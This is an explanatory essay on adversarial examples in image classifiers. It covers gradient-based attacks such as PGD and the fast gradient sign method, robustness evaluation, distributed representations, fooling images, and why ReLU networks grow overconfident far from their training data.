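# Adversarial examples and the gap between learned representations and the training distribution

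## What adversarial examples, distributed representations and training distributions are

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small perturbation chosen to make a classifier mislabel it. The standard cases are images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that an image-recognition network labelled correctly, changed the pixels by amounts too small to notice, and got the network to label every altered copy "ostrich". Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues report in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) that virtually all applications of deep networks have the same weakness.

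Much of the research on adversarial examples treats them as a security problem, but they are also a puzzle about learning. A network that scores well on images outside its training set must have learned something general about those images, yet it misclassifies an adversarial example that differs only slightly from one of them. Understanding why this is odd requires knowing how a classifier computes a label, how researchers measure its robustness, how a network represents concepts in its inner layers, and where the training data lie among all possible inputs.

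### How a classifier computes a label

A classifier is a function from a list of numbers to a label. For an image, the numbers are pixel values, usually rescaled to between 0 and 1. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each input is a vector of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, horse and truck, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each input has 3,072 numbers.

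A deep neural network works through such a vector layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer has one output per class. These outputs are the logits, z, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

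pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's label is the class with the highest value, and people usually read that value as the network's confidence. Softmax has no output for "none of these", so even when the input is random noise, the values sum to 1 and some class has the highest value. A classifier therefore divides the whole input space into labeled regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where regions with different labels meet.

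Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. A training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

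The same calculation works for the input. Hold the weights fixed and take the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels, and the result states how fast the loss rises or falls as each pixel gets brighter. For a small perturbation r,

L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + r · ∇ₓL(x)

so a perturbation that lines up with the gradient raises the loss quickly. Anyone who has the weights can compute this gradient at little more than the cost of running the network. Nearly all methods for making adversarial examples start from it.

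### Perturbation budgets and robust accuracy

Most of the literature measures the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The two can differ greatly for the same perturbation. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by 8/255, or about 0.031, the L-infinity norm of the change is 0.031, while its L2 norm is 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.74.

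The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of robust networks with fixed budgets. For CIFAR-10, the budget is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm or 0.5 in the L2 norm. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, it is 4/255 in the L-infinity norm. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight steps up or down. Researchers pick budgets small enough that no allowed change should alter the true label. Croce and colleagues concede that resistance to such perturbations is necessary for robustness but far from sufficient.

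Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute that for a network of useful size, and the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run attacks and report the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried. This figure is an upper bound on true robustness, because an image counts as correct whenever the attack fails, even if a better search would have found a perturbation that fools the classifier.

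The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made common. It starts from the image, or from a random point within the budget around it, and repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here y is the correct label and α is a step size. Each step moves every pixel up or down by α, whichever raises the loss. Π then moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε. The loss is not a simple function of the pixels, so PGD could get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses for a given image were all close together, which is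 some evidence that PGD does not get stuck in this way.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, described how PGD can make a weak network look robust. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant leaves its labels unchanged, but pushes the probability of the winning class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. They showed this on a published CIFAR-10 network whose gradient vanished at almost every pixel. When they divided its logits by a constant, the same attack worked much better and the measured robustness dropped.

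Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images for which the previous ones failed. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The fourth queries only the network's outputs and needs no gradient. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers and in all but two cases got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, with a drop of more than 10% for 13 of the classifiers.

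An ordinary CIFAR-10 network in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) has a clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered test images, of 94.78%. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 0% because AutoAttack succeeds on every image. The most robust CIFAR-10 network that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists for the same budget was trained on perturbed images, a method called adversarial training. It reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. For about 18% of test images, even this network classifies the original correctly but misclassifies some nearly identical copy.

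### Distributed representations

Each layer between a network's input pixels and its output logits turns the image into a list of activations, one per unit. This list is the layer's representation of the image, and it could encode the image's contents in more than one way.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguishes local from distributed representations, a distinction the field still uses. In a local representation, each concept has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each concept is represented by a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts. One attraction of distributed representations is their capacity, since ten on-off units can represent only ten concepts in a local code but have 1,024 different patterns.

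Hinton and colleagues put more weight on generalisation. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. In a local code, this changes the connections of the chimpanzee unit and leaves the gorilla unit alone. In a distributed code, the patterns for chimpanzee and gorilla overlap, so changing the connections for one also affects the other, and the network then predicts that gorillas like onions too. This is useful when the two items are alike but harmful when they are unrelated, an effect Hinton and colleagues called interference. Making every item's pattern orthogonal to all the others (so that no pattern has any component along another) prevents interference, but it also removes the automatic generalisation.

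A distributed code is naturally read along directions in the space of a layer's activations. If φ(x) is the vector of activations that an image x produces in some layer, and v is any direction in that space, then φ(x) · v measures how far the activations point along v. Reading a single unit is the special case where v has a 1 in that unit's place and 0 everywhere else. Both kinds of reading give a feature, which is a function of the input that a classifier can use as evidence for a label.

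### The training distribution and its surroundings

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training inputs and their labels come. A classifier should have a low expected loss over this whole distribution, but a training algorithm can directly lower only the average loss on a finite sample from it. The difference between these two losses is the generalisation gap, which researchers estimate by testing the network on fresh samples. High test accuracy is therefore evidence only about inputs that the distribution is likely to produce.

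With 256 possible values at each of 3,072 positions, the number of possible CIFAR-10 images is roughly a 1 followed by 7,400 zeros, and nearly all of them look like static. Salvatore and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the natural images of a single CIFAR-10 class take up, and got about 10 with one method and about 20 with another, out of 3,072. Natural inputs are usually pictured as lying on or near a data manifold, a low-dimensional surface in input space. Turning a cat's head a little moves the image along this surface, while adding faint independent speckle to every pixel moves it off the surface, in what is called an off-manifold direction. The manifold is an assumption, but estimates like these make it a reasonable one.

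Inputs can also drift from the training distribution without anyone intending it. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network receives in use and those of its training distribution. Croce and colleagues keep a separate leaderboard for common corruptions, which imitate natural changes to a picture. For this leaderboard, they average accuracy over types and severities of corruption, because no attacker is looking for the worst case. These corruptions are easy to see, unlike adversarial perturbations.

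### The two findings of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues reported two results about networks that were among the best at the time. The first is about how networks represent concepts. Earlier researchers had interpreted a hidden unit by looking for what the images that activate it most have in common. Szegedy and colleagues did this with held-out MNIST digits and found units that respond to, for example, a round stroke at the bottom of the digit. Then they picked random directions v and collected the images with the highest φ(x) · v, where φ(x) is the vector of a layer's activations for image x. These images had just as much in common; for one random direction, they were digits with a loop at the lower left. The same happened with AlexNet, a network for ImageNet photographs. They concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and that the directions of individual units are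 not special.

The evidence was a few rows of images judged by eye, and a later test qualifies the conclusion. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) used images in which people had marked the regions showing each of 1,197 concepts. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the places where it responded most strongly overlapped enough with the marked regions. They tested the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Then they randomly rotated the layer's activation space, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones, and counted again. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, so the units in this network line up with nameable concepts far better than random directions do.

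A rotation loses no information, however, and Zhou and colleagues found that it barely reduces accuracy. When they retrained the upper layers of a scene network on rotated activations, it reached 51.7%, against 51.9% without the rotation. So part of the first finding holds, because the space contains what the later layers need for classification, and they can use it whichever way its axes point.

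The second finding is the adversarial examples themselves. Szegedy and colleagues started from an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest perturbation r for which the network labels x + r as l while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. An exact solution is out of reach, so they minimised a weighted sum,

c·|r| + L(x + r, l)

in which the first term keeps the perturbation small and the second pulls the image towards the wrong label. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, and searched over the weight c for a perturbation that was only just large enough. It worked on every sample they tried, in every network they studied.

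They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. On MNIST, a distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, both for a linear classifier and for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each. They also tested Gaussian noise, an independent random amount added to each pixel, with a standard deviation of 1. A person could hardly read the digits, but accuracy was still 51%. In the L2 norm, the adversarial change has a length of about 1.7 and the noise a length of about 28. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, and a random direction is nearly always harmless. For AlexNet, the average distortion was even smaller, at 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 steps in pixel value.

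Szegedy and colleagues also calculated how much AlexNet could amplify a perturbation. For each of its eight layers of weights, they computed an upper bound on the factor by which the layer can stretch a change in its input. The bounds range from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth, and their product is about 790,000. Small bounds would have ruled out adversarial examples, but these allow a tiny change in the pixels to become a huge one in the output. They don't prove that this happens, because there may be no perturbation that reaches the bound in every layer.

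### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether each network has its own set of adversarial examples, which could happen because every training run starts from different random weights. They made adversarial examples from the MNIST training images for one network and gave them to others. The networks included linear classifiers with different amounts of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), networks with two hidden layers of 100 or of 200 units, and a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The error rates selected here from their results are for the three networks that make almost no mistakes on the unaltered images.

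| Perturbed images | Distortion | Error, 100-unit network | Error, 200-unit network | Error, autoencoder network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for linear classifier, weak decay | 0.062 | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Made for linear classifier, medium decay | 0.1 | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Made for linear classifier, strong decay | 0.14 | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| Made for 100-unit network | 0.058 | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
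| Made for 200-unit network | 0.065 | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Made for autoencoder network | 0.086 | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |

Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another, which is called transfer, but the rate varies widely here. Some rates are barely above those for noise. The high rates come from examples made for the linear classifiers with more weight decay. These examples also have the largest distortions, which may explain part of the effect. Distortion size can't explain all of it, because noise of 0.3 causes far fewer errors than a transferred perturbation of 0.14. Transfer to the linear classifiers is harder to judge because they already mislabel between 6.7% and 21.2% of the unaltered training images.

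All these networks had learned from the same images, though, so they might have shared the quirks of that sample. Szegedy and colleagues therefore split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. They then made adversarial versions of the test images for the first network. At the minimal distortion, the second network mislabelled 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% for noise of similar size. When they scaled the same perturbations up to a distortion of 0.1, the second network mislabelled 43%, compared with 2.8% for noise of that size. A third network, with a different design but trained on the first half, mislabelled 98% of the scaled-up examples.

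Simple overfitting can't explain the 43%. If the perturbation worked only because the first network had fitted accidents of its own 30,000 images, it should harm the second network about as much as random noise does, because that network was trained on different images and would have fitted different accidents. Instead, it does about fifteen times as much harm as noise. Whatever the perturbation exploits must be common to both networks. It could come from the distribution behind both halves of the data, the shared design or the shared training method, and the experiment does not separate these. The gap between 98% and 43% suggests that the particular sample also matters a good deal. The experiment used only small networks trained on handwritten digits.

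Szegedy and colleagues suggested that a network can generalise well and still fail very close to the data because adversarial examples might form pockets of extremely low probability. These pockets would be too rare to turn up in a test set, but so densely scattered that one lies near almost every test image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. They said they did not know how common the pockets are.

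Both findings concern the mapping from pixels to activations that a network learns in training. On held-out images, this mapping groups inputs by what they have in common along almost any direction in activation space. After a small change to the pixels, in a direction that natural data rarely if ever take, it places a clearly legible digit with the wrong class. The findings raise the question of how a representation that works on the data behaves on other inputs.

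Researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis found no consensus on the mechanism, and Salvatore and colleagues found none in March 2026. In August 2026, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* still described the origins of adversarial examples as an open area of research.

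## Why networks label inputs far from anything they were trained on

A training set gives the correct label for a limited number of inputs, and a classifier has to extend those labels to all the others. A nearest-neighbour classifier does this in the simplest way, by storing the training examples and giving each new input the label of the closest one. This relies on the smoothness assumption, that inputs close to each other usually have the same label. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, call this approach local generalisation. Decision trees also depend on it, as do kernel machines with a Gaussian kernel, which weight each training example by its closeness to the new input.

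A local method needs an example near every place where the answer changes, and there may be far too many such places. Suppose a photograph of a face is described by twenty yes-or-no properties, such as whether the person wears glasses. These properties combine in 2²⁰, or about a million, ways, so if the correct output can differ for each combination, a local method needs about a million examples. A network with a distributed representation can have one feature for each property. It can learn what glasses look like from some faces and recognise them on faces whose combinations of properties were absent from its training data. Bengio and his co-authors attribute the gain to re-use, because the same parameters serve many inputs that are not near neighbours of each other.

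### Counting regions

Threshold units, a simple kind of hidden unit, show how large the gain can be. A threshold unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the input has two numbers, the unit divides the plane along a straight line, with 1 on one side and 0 on the other. In d dimensions, it divides the space along a hyperplane, a flat surface with d − 1 dimensions. With n units, every input gets a code of n zeros and ones, and the inputs that share a code form a region.

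How many regions can n lines make in the plane? With no lines, there is one region. Each new line crosses all the earlier ones, provided that no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. The nth line crosses n − 1 others, which cut it into n pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. The count therefore runs 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, and so on, and reaches 56 with ten lines. In d dimensions, the maximum is

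C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. For ten units in the plane, this is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56.

Ten units in the plane have 30 parameters, two weights and a threshold each, and can divide it into 56 regions. A method that stores one prototype per region would need 56 prototypes to do the same. In ten dimensions, 100 units have 1,100 parameters and can make about 19 trillion regions. *Representation Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, uses this count to explain why distributed representations generalise. Fitting fewer parameters takes fewer examples, even when the parameters describe a very large number of regions.

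Most of these regions may contain no training example. Twenty examples in the plane can occupy at most 20 of the 56 regions, so at least 36 are empty. The next layer still computes an output from the code of each empty region. For example, suppose three units divide the plane into seven regions, and the output is the score 3h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃, where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the zeros and ones of the code. A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. Suppose also that only three of the seven regions contain examples.

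| Code (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Training examples | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | class A | 3 | A |
| 0, 1, 0 | class A | 1 | A |
| 0, 0, 1 | class B | −2 | B |
| 1, 1, 0 | none | 4 | A |
| 1, 0, 1 | none | 1 | A |
| 0, 1, 1 | none | −1 | B |
| 1, 1, 1 | none | 2 | A |

The score labels all the examples correctly, and the highest score is in an empty region. If the weight on h₂ were 3 instead of 1, the examples would still have the right labels, but the region 0, 1, 1 would switch from B to A. The training data are consistent with either label there. They constrain the weights, and the weights determine the labels of the empty regions as a by-product. Those labels are right if the features add up in this way for the task, but the training loss doesn't measure whether they do.

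Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so three units with two inputs can't realise all eight possible codes. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) uses this limit to prove that a representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are yes-or-no concepts for linear readouts to separate every combination of them. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a layer of 200 threshold units can realise all 2²⁰⁰ codes, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, but the 60,000 training images can occupy at most 60,000 of those regions. According to *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026), the number of regions per parameter can grow exponentially with the number of layers. These counts are maxima, and a trained network may have far fewer regions.

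The network also cannot label each region independently, because a linear output on 200 units has only 201 parameters per class, far too few for 10⁶⁰ regions. The textbook chapter gives this limit as another reason such networks generalise well. A classifier for "person" does not need to treat a woman with glasses differently from a man without them, and only an odd task would require one class for red cars and green trucks and another for green cars and red trucks. The labels in empty regions are therefore extrapolations from a restricted family of rules. These extrapolations are often good, as test accuracy shows for the empty regions that natural images reach.

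### The premise that adversarial examples refute

Before 2013, the case for deep networks relied on their ability to generalize far beyond the training examples. Szegedy and colleagues restated the argument, which they took from Bengio, to show what was left implicit in it. Two photographs of the same object from different viewpoints can be far apart in pixel space yet share a label and much of their statistical structure. According to the argument, a deep stack of nonlinear layers can pick up this shared structure, so what it learns from one view carries over to the other. The network can then assign sensible probabilities in parts of the input space with no training example nearby. Szegedy and colleagues called this assumption about how labels extend to such regions a "non-local generalization prior".

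The argument also depends on an unstated premise that the network already behaves well close to the training examples. For a small enough radius around a training image, every input within that radius should get a high probability for the correct class. Hardly anyone would have thought this needed stating, because an imperceptible change doesn't normally alter what a picture shows, and learning to recognise an object from a new angle looks much harder than recognising the same picture with faint speckle on it. Adversarial examples refute this premise but not the stated ones, since the networks in question did label new photographs well.

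It was a mistake to assume that local generalisation is easy and comes with the harder kind. A nearest-neighbour classifier generalises locally by design, because its output at a point depends on the examples around it. A network has no such mechanism. Its output near a training image depends on weights that were also shaped by all the other images. In Hinton's example, learning about chimpanzees changes the response to gorillas. Training pushes the network towards the right label at the image itself but does not directly limit how fast the output changes as the input moves away.

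### Noise and fooling images

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images out of about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. A small sample can still be enough to learn a rule for a huge space. Someone could learn the rule "call the image bright if its average pixel value is above 128" from a few hundred examples and apply it to nearly all 10⁷³⁹⁸ images without error. Nearly all possible images are also static, and a classifier that failed only on static would cause little trouble in use. The two counts therefore don't prove that a network's behaviour is almost entirely arbitrary. How a network responds to inputs unlike its training data matters more, and several experiments have measured this.

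Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fed MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers noise, drawing each pixel value independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Such an input belongs to no class, so they counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 0.5. They mainly tested maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. They also tested softmax regression, which is a linear classifier, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored centre.

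| Classifier | Trained on | Errors on noise | Mean confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output per class | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Softmax, which forces the outputs to sum to 1, accounts for part of the problem, since replacing it with separate outputs reduced the error rate from 98% to 68%. The linear classifier also fails, so the problem does not require depth. The errors were spread very unevenly across the classes. The MNIST network labeled 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s, and the CIFAR-10 network labeled nearly half of its false positives as frogs.

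However, about two thirds of the values from this normal distribution fall outside the 0 to 1 range of MNIST pixels, so much of this noise was not a possible image. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, made noise that stays within the range. They shuffled the pixels of training images or drew pixels at random, then blurred the result and stretched its contrast. A normally trained MNIST network had a mean confidence of 46% on these images, compared with 99% on real test digits. Mean confidence on the noise was 82.5% for the CIFAR-10 network and 72% for the network trained on SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. The correct value for ten classes would be 10%, so all three networks were overconfident, but the MNIST network was much less overconfident than the Gaussian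 test suggests.

Hein and colleagues also ran PGD from each noise image to find the input with the highest confidence within an L-infinity distance of 0.3. On every dataset, the mean confidence rose to 100% to three decimal places, and the images still looked like noise. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise without losing accuracy on digits, but a single gradient step away from the noise was enough to fool it again.

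In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for "fooling images", meaningless images that a network would assign to a particular class. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of images and keeps the highest-confidence image found so far for each class. In one version, the algorithm changed pixels independently, which produced static. In the other, it changed a small formula that computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced symmetric, repeating patterns.

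Fewer than 50 generations of evolution produced both static and regular patterns that an MNIST network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence, though no person would take them for digits. AlexNet, trained on the thousand ImageNet classes, was harder to fool. Its median confidence on the static was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although its confidence exceeded 99% for 45 classes. Its median confidence on the regular patterns was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs.

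The patterns often contained a fragment of the class they imitated. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white ground, and the "starfish" had orange on the blue of water. Many repeated one element, and when Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the copies, the network's confidence usually dropped a little. This is consistent with a network that adds up evidence from features. Red stitching is good evidence for a baseball in natural photographs because it seldom appears there without one, so training did not require the network to learn that the rest of the ball must also be there.

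Fooling images also carry over between networks. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64% of the patterns evolved for one of them. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on about 20%, still far above the 0.1% expected by chance for a thousand equally likely classes. So the patterns depend partly on features that different networks learn from the same photographs, and partly on the peculiarities of one network.

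Nguyen and colleagues tried to prevent these errors by adding fooling images to the training set as a separate class. On MNIST, they repeated this for 15 rounds, until the extra class made up a quarter of the training images, but evolution still found new fooling images with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, a single round reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, made with the same kind of formula, into the fooling class. It had learned to recognise that style of image rather than to give low confidence to unfamiliar inputs in general.

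Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that these classifiers learn only the probability of a label given an input. Training rewards them for placing decision boundaries between the classes, and has no term for how probable the input is. In a high-dimensional space, the region on one side of a boundary can be vastly larger than the part the training examples occupy. An image deep inside such a region gets a high confidence because it is far from the boundary, even if it is also far from every training example.

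### Confidence along a ray

ReLU networks, a large family, provably make high-confidence predictions far from the training data. Their nonlinearity replaces negative values with zero, so each unit is either off, with output zero, or on, with an output that is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. As long as the same units stay on, the whole network is an affine function, meaning that each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, and the network follows one affine formula in each.

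Some of these regions must extend to infinity. *On the Compressive Power of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2017) gives the number for a single layer. When m hyperplanes divide d-dimensional space into as many regions as possible, C(m − 1, d) of the regions are bounded and the rest widen outwards like cones. For example, ten lines in the plane can make 36 bounded regions and 20 unbounded ones. If there are no more hyperplanes than dimensions, as in a layer of 200 units with 784 input pixels, none of the regions is bounded.

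Hein and colleagues' proof follows a ray. Take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that αx moves away from the origin in a straight line. Each region is convex, which means that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A ray that leaves a region can therefore never return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In this last region, the logit for class k is

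zₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ holds the region's weights for class k and aₖ is a constant. The gap between two logits is then α times a fixed number, plus another fixed number, so it grows without limit unless vₖ · x is exactly the same for both classes. Softmax turns a growing gap into a confidence that approaches 1.

Suppose a network with two classes has logits 0.5α + 1 and 0.2α + 3 in the last region. The gap between them is 0.3α − 2, so the confidence in the first class is 73% at α = 10 (a gap of 1), 98.2% at α = 20 (a gap of 4) and 99.995% at α = 40 (a gap of 10). The confidence rises as the input moves further from all the data, although the move adds no evidence for either class. Dividing the logits by a constant, a standard way to correct overconfidence, doesn't prevent this, because the confidence still reaches the same values further along the ray.

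The theorem holds for almost every x, with exceptions only where two classes tie exactly for the largest vₖ · x. It also requires that no region has identical weights for two classes. Hein and colleagues consider such identical weights hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. A more serious restriction is that the ray must extend forever. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to images.

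Hein and colleagues multiplied images of uniform noise by α until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median α was 1.5 for the MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. After they clipped the results back to the permitted range, more than 98% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. At α = 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to full brightness, so a typical CIFAR-10 case is a mostly white square with scattered specks. High confidence on meaningless inputs therefore also occurs within the range of real images, which the proof doesn't cover.

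Training can reduce the problem without removing it. Hein and colleagues trained a second set of networks to spread their confidence evenly over the classes, both on noise and on the worst input that PGD found near each noise image. On CIFAR-10, this reduced mean confidence on the worst-case noise from 100% to 11.2%, and test error fell slightly, from 8.87% to 8.44%. But scaling still produced 99.9% confidence, at a median α of 45.3. On unfamiliar photographs, the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence fell from 80% to 26.3% for the house numbers of SVHN but stayed at 76.4% for CIFAR-100, whose classes are different. Hein and colleagues observed that confidence is harder to reduce on images structured more like the training images.

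### Networks that respond only near their examples

RBF networks, by contrast, become less certain far from the training data. An RBF unit has a centre c and outputs exp(−γ‖x − c‖²), which is 1 at the centre and shrinks rapidly with distance, at a rate that γ sets. In the version that Hein and colleagues analysed, the centres are the training examples and each logit is a weighted sum of these outputs. Far from every example, all the logits are nearly zero because the outputs are, so softmax gives each of K classes a probability close to 1/K. With one centre, γ = 1, and two classes whose logits are 10 times the unit's output and 0, the confidence is 99.995% at the centre, 97.5% at distance 1, 54.6% at distance 2 and 50.03% at distance 3.

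Networks can differ widely in how confident they are when they mislabel adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed MNIST test images with the fast gradient sign method, changing each pixel by at most 0.25. A shallow RBF network mislabelled 55.4% of the perturbed images, but its mean confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. Its confidence can fall below 10% because it has a separate output for each of the ten classes, and the outputs need not sum to 1. Under the same attack, a maxout network mislabelled 89.4% of the images, with a mean confidence of 97.6% on its mistakes.

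However, RBF units generalise poorly. An RBF unit measures distance in pixels, and moving a digit a few pixels to the side can put it far enough from the original that the unit stops responding. Covering every position, slant and thickness would take a centre for each, which is the prototype-per-region problem again. Goodfellow and colleagues described the choice as one between precision and recall. A linear unit responds to everything in a certain direction, including new variants of a class but also many inputs that don't belong to it. An RBF unit avoids responding to those unrelated inputs, but it also misses most of the variants.

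These experiments don't rule out a network with both advantages. Goodfellow and colleagues tried several deeper models with RBF-like units, but every one that damped its responses enough to resist adversarial perturbations also had a high error on its own training set. That high error reflects a failure to train such models with the methods of 2014. Four years later, Hein and colleagues still called it a very important open problem to find a class of neural networks with a guarantee like that of RBF networks.

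## Linear response in high dimensions

A linear unit responds to everything in a certain direction. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this property causes adversarial examples and that deep networks are too linear, whereas earlier speculation had blamed their extreme nonlinearity, perhaps together with overfitting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still presents the linear calculation as the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are not just numerical accidents.

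### Many small changes that add up

Take a linear unit with n weights w and an input x of n numbers. A perturbation η changes the unit's output from w · x to w · x + w · η. If each pixel may change by at most ε, the output rises most when every pixel with a positive weight goes up by ε and every pixel with a negative weight goes down by ε. This perturbation is η = ε·sign(w). It makes every term of w · η positive, so the terms add up to

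w · η = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·m·n

where m is the average size of a weight. The budget ε limits each pixel separately and stays the same as n grows, but the shift in the output grows in proportion to n.

For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. With a budget of 8/255 and weights that all have size 0.01, changes that match the signs of the weights shift the output by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or 0.96, although each input value contributes only about 0.0003. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the terms cancel, and a typical shift is ε·m·√n, or about 0.017. The matched changes therefore have about 55 times the effect of random ones of the same size. If the unit's output is the gap between two logits, a shift of 0.96 is enough to reverse a decision made with 70% confidence, while a shift of 0.017 would barely change the confidence.

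### The fast gradient sign method

Deep networks are nonlinear, but many are nearly linear over short distances in input space. ReLU and maxout units are piecewise linear, and designers chose them partly because they make training easier. Sigmoid units follow an S-shaped curve, but practitioners tune sigmoid networks so that the units stay mostly on the curve's nearly straight middle part. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected that a perturbation derived for a linear model would also harm a deep network's performance.

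To find one, they used the first-order approximation of the loss, in which the gradient takes the place of w. The best perturbation within the budget is then

η = ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This is the single step of the fast gradient sign method.

The method finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, because the loss depends on x only through w · x. A logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which the attack raised to 99% at ε = 0.25. On all ten digits, with the same ε, softmax regression mislabelled 99.9% of the perturbed images, compared with 89.4% for the maxout network. A convolutional maxout network mislabelled 87.15% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1, assigning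 the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

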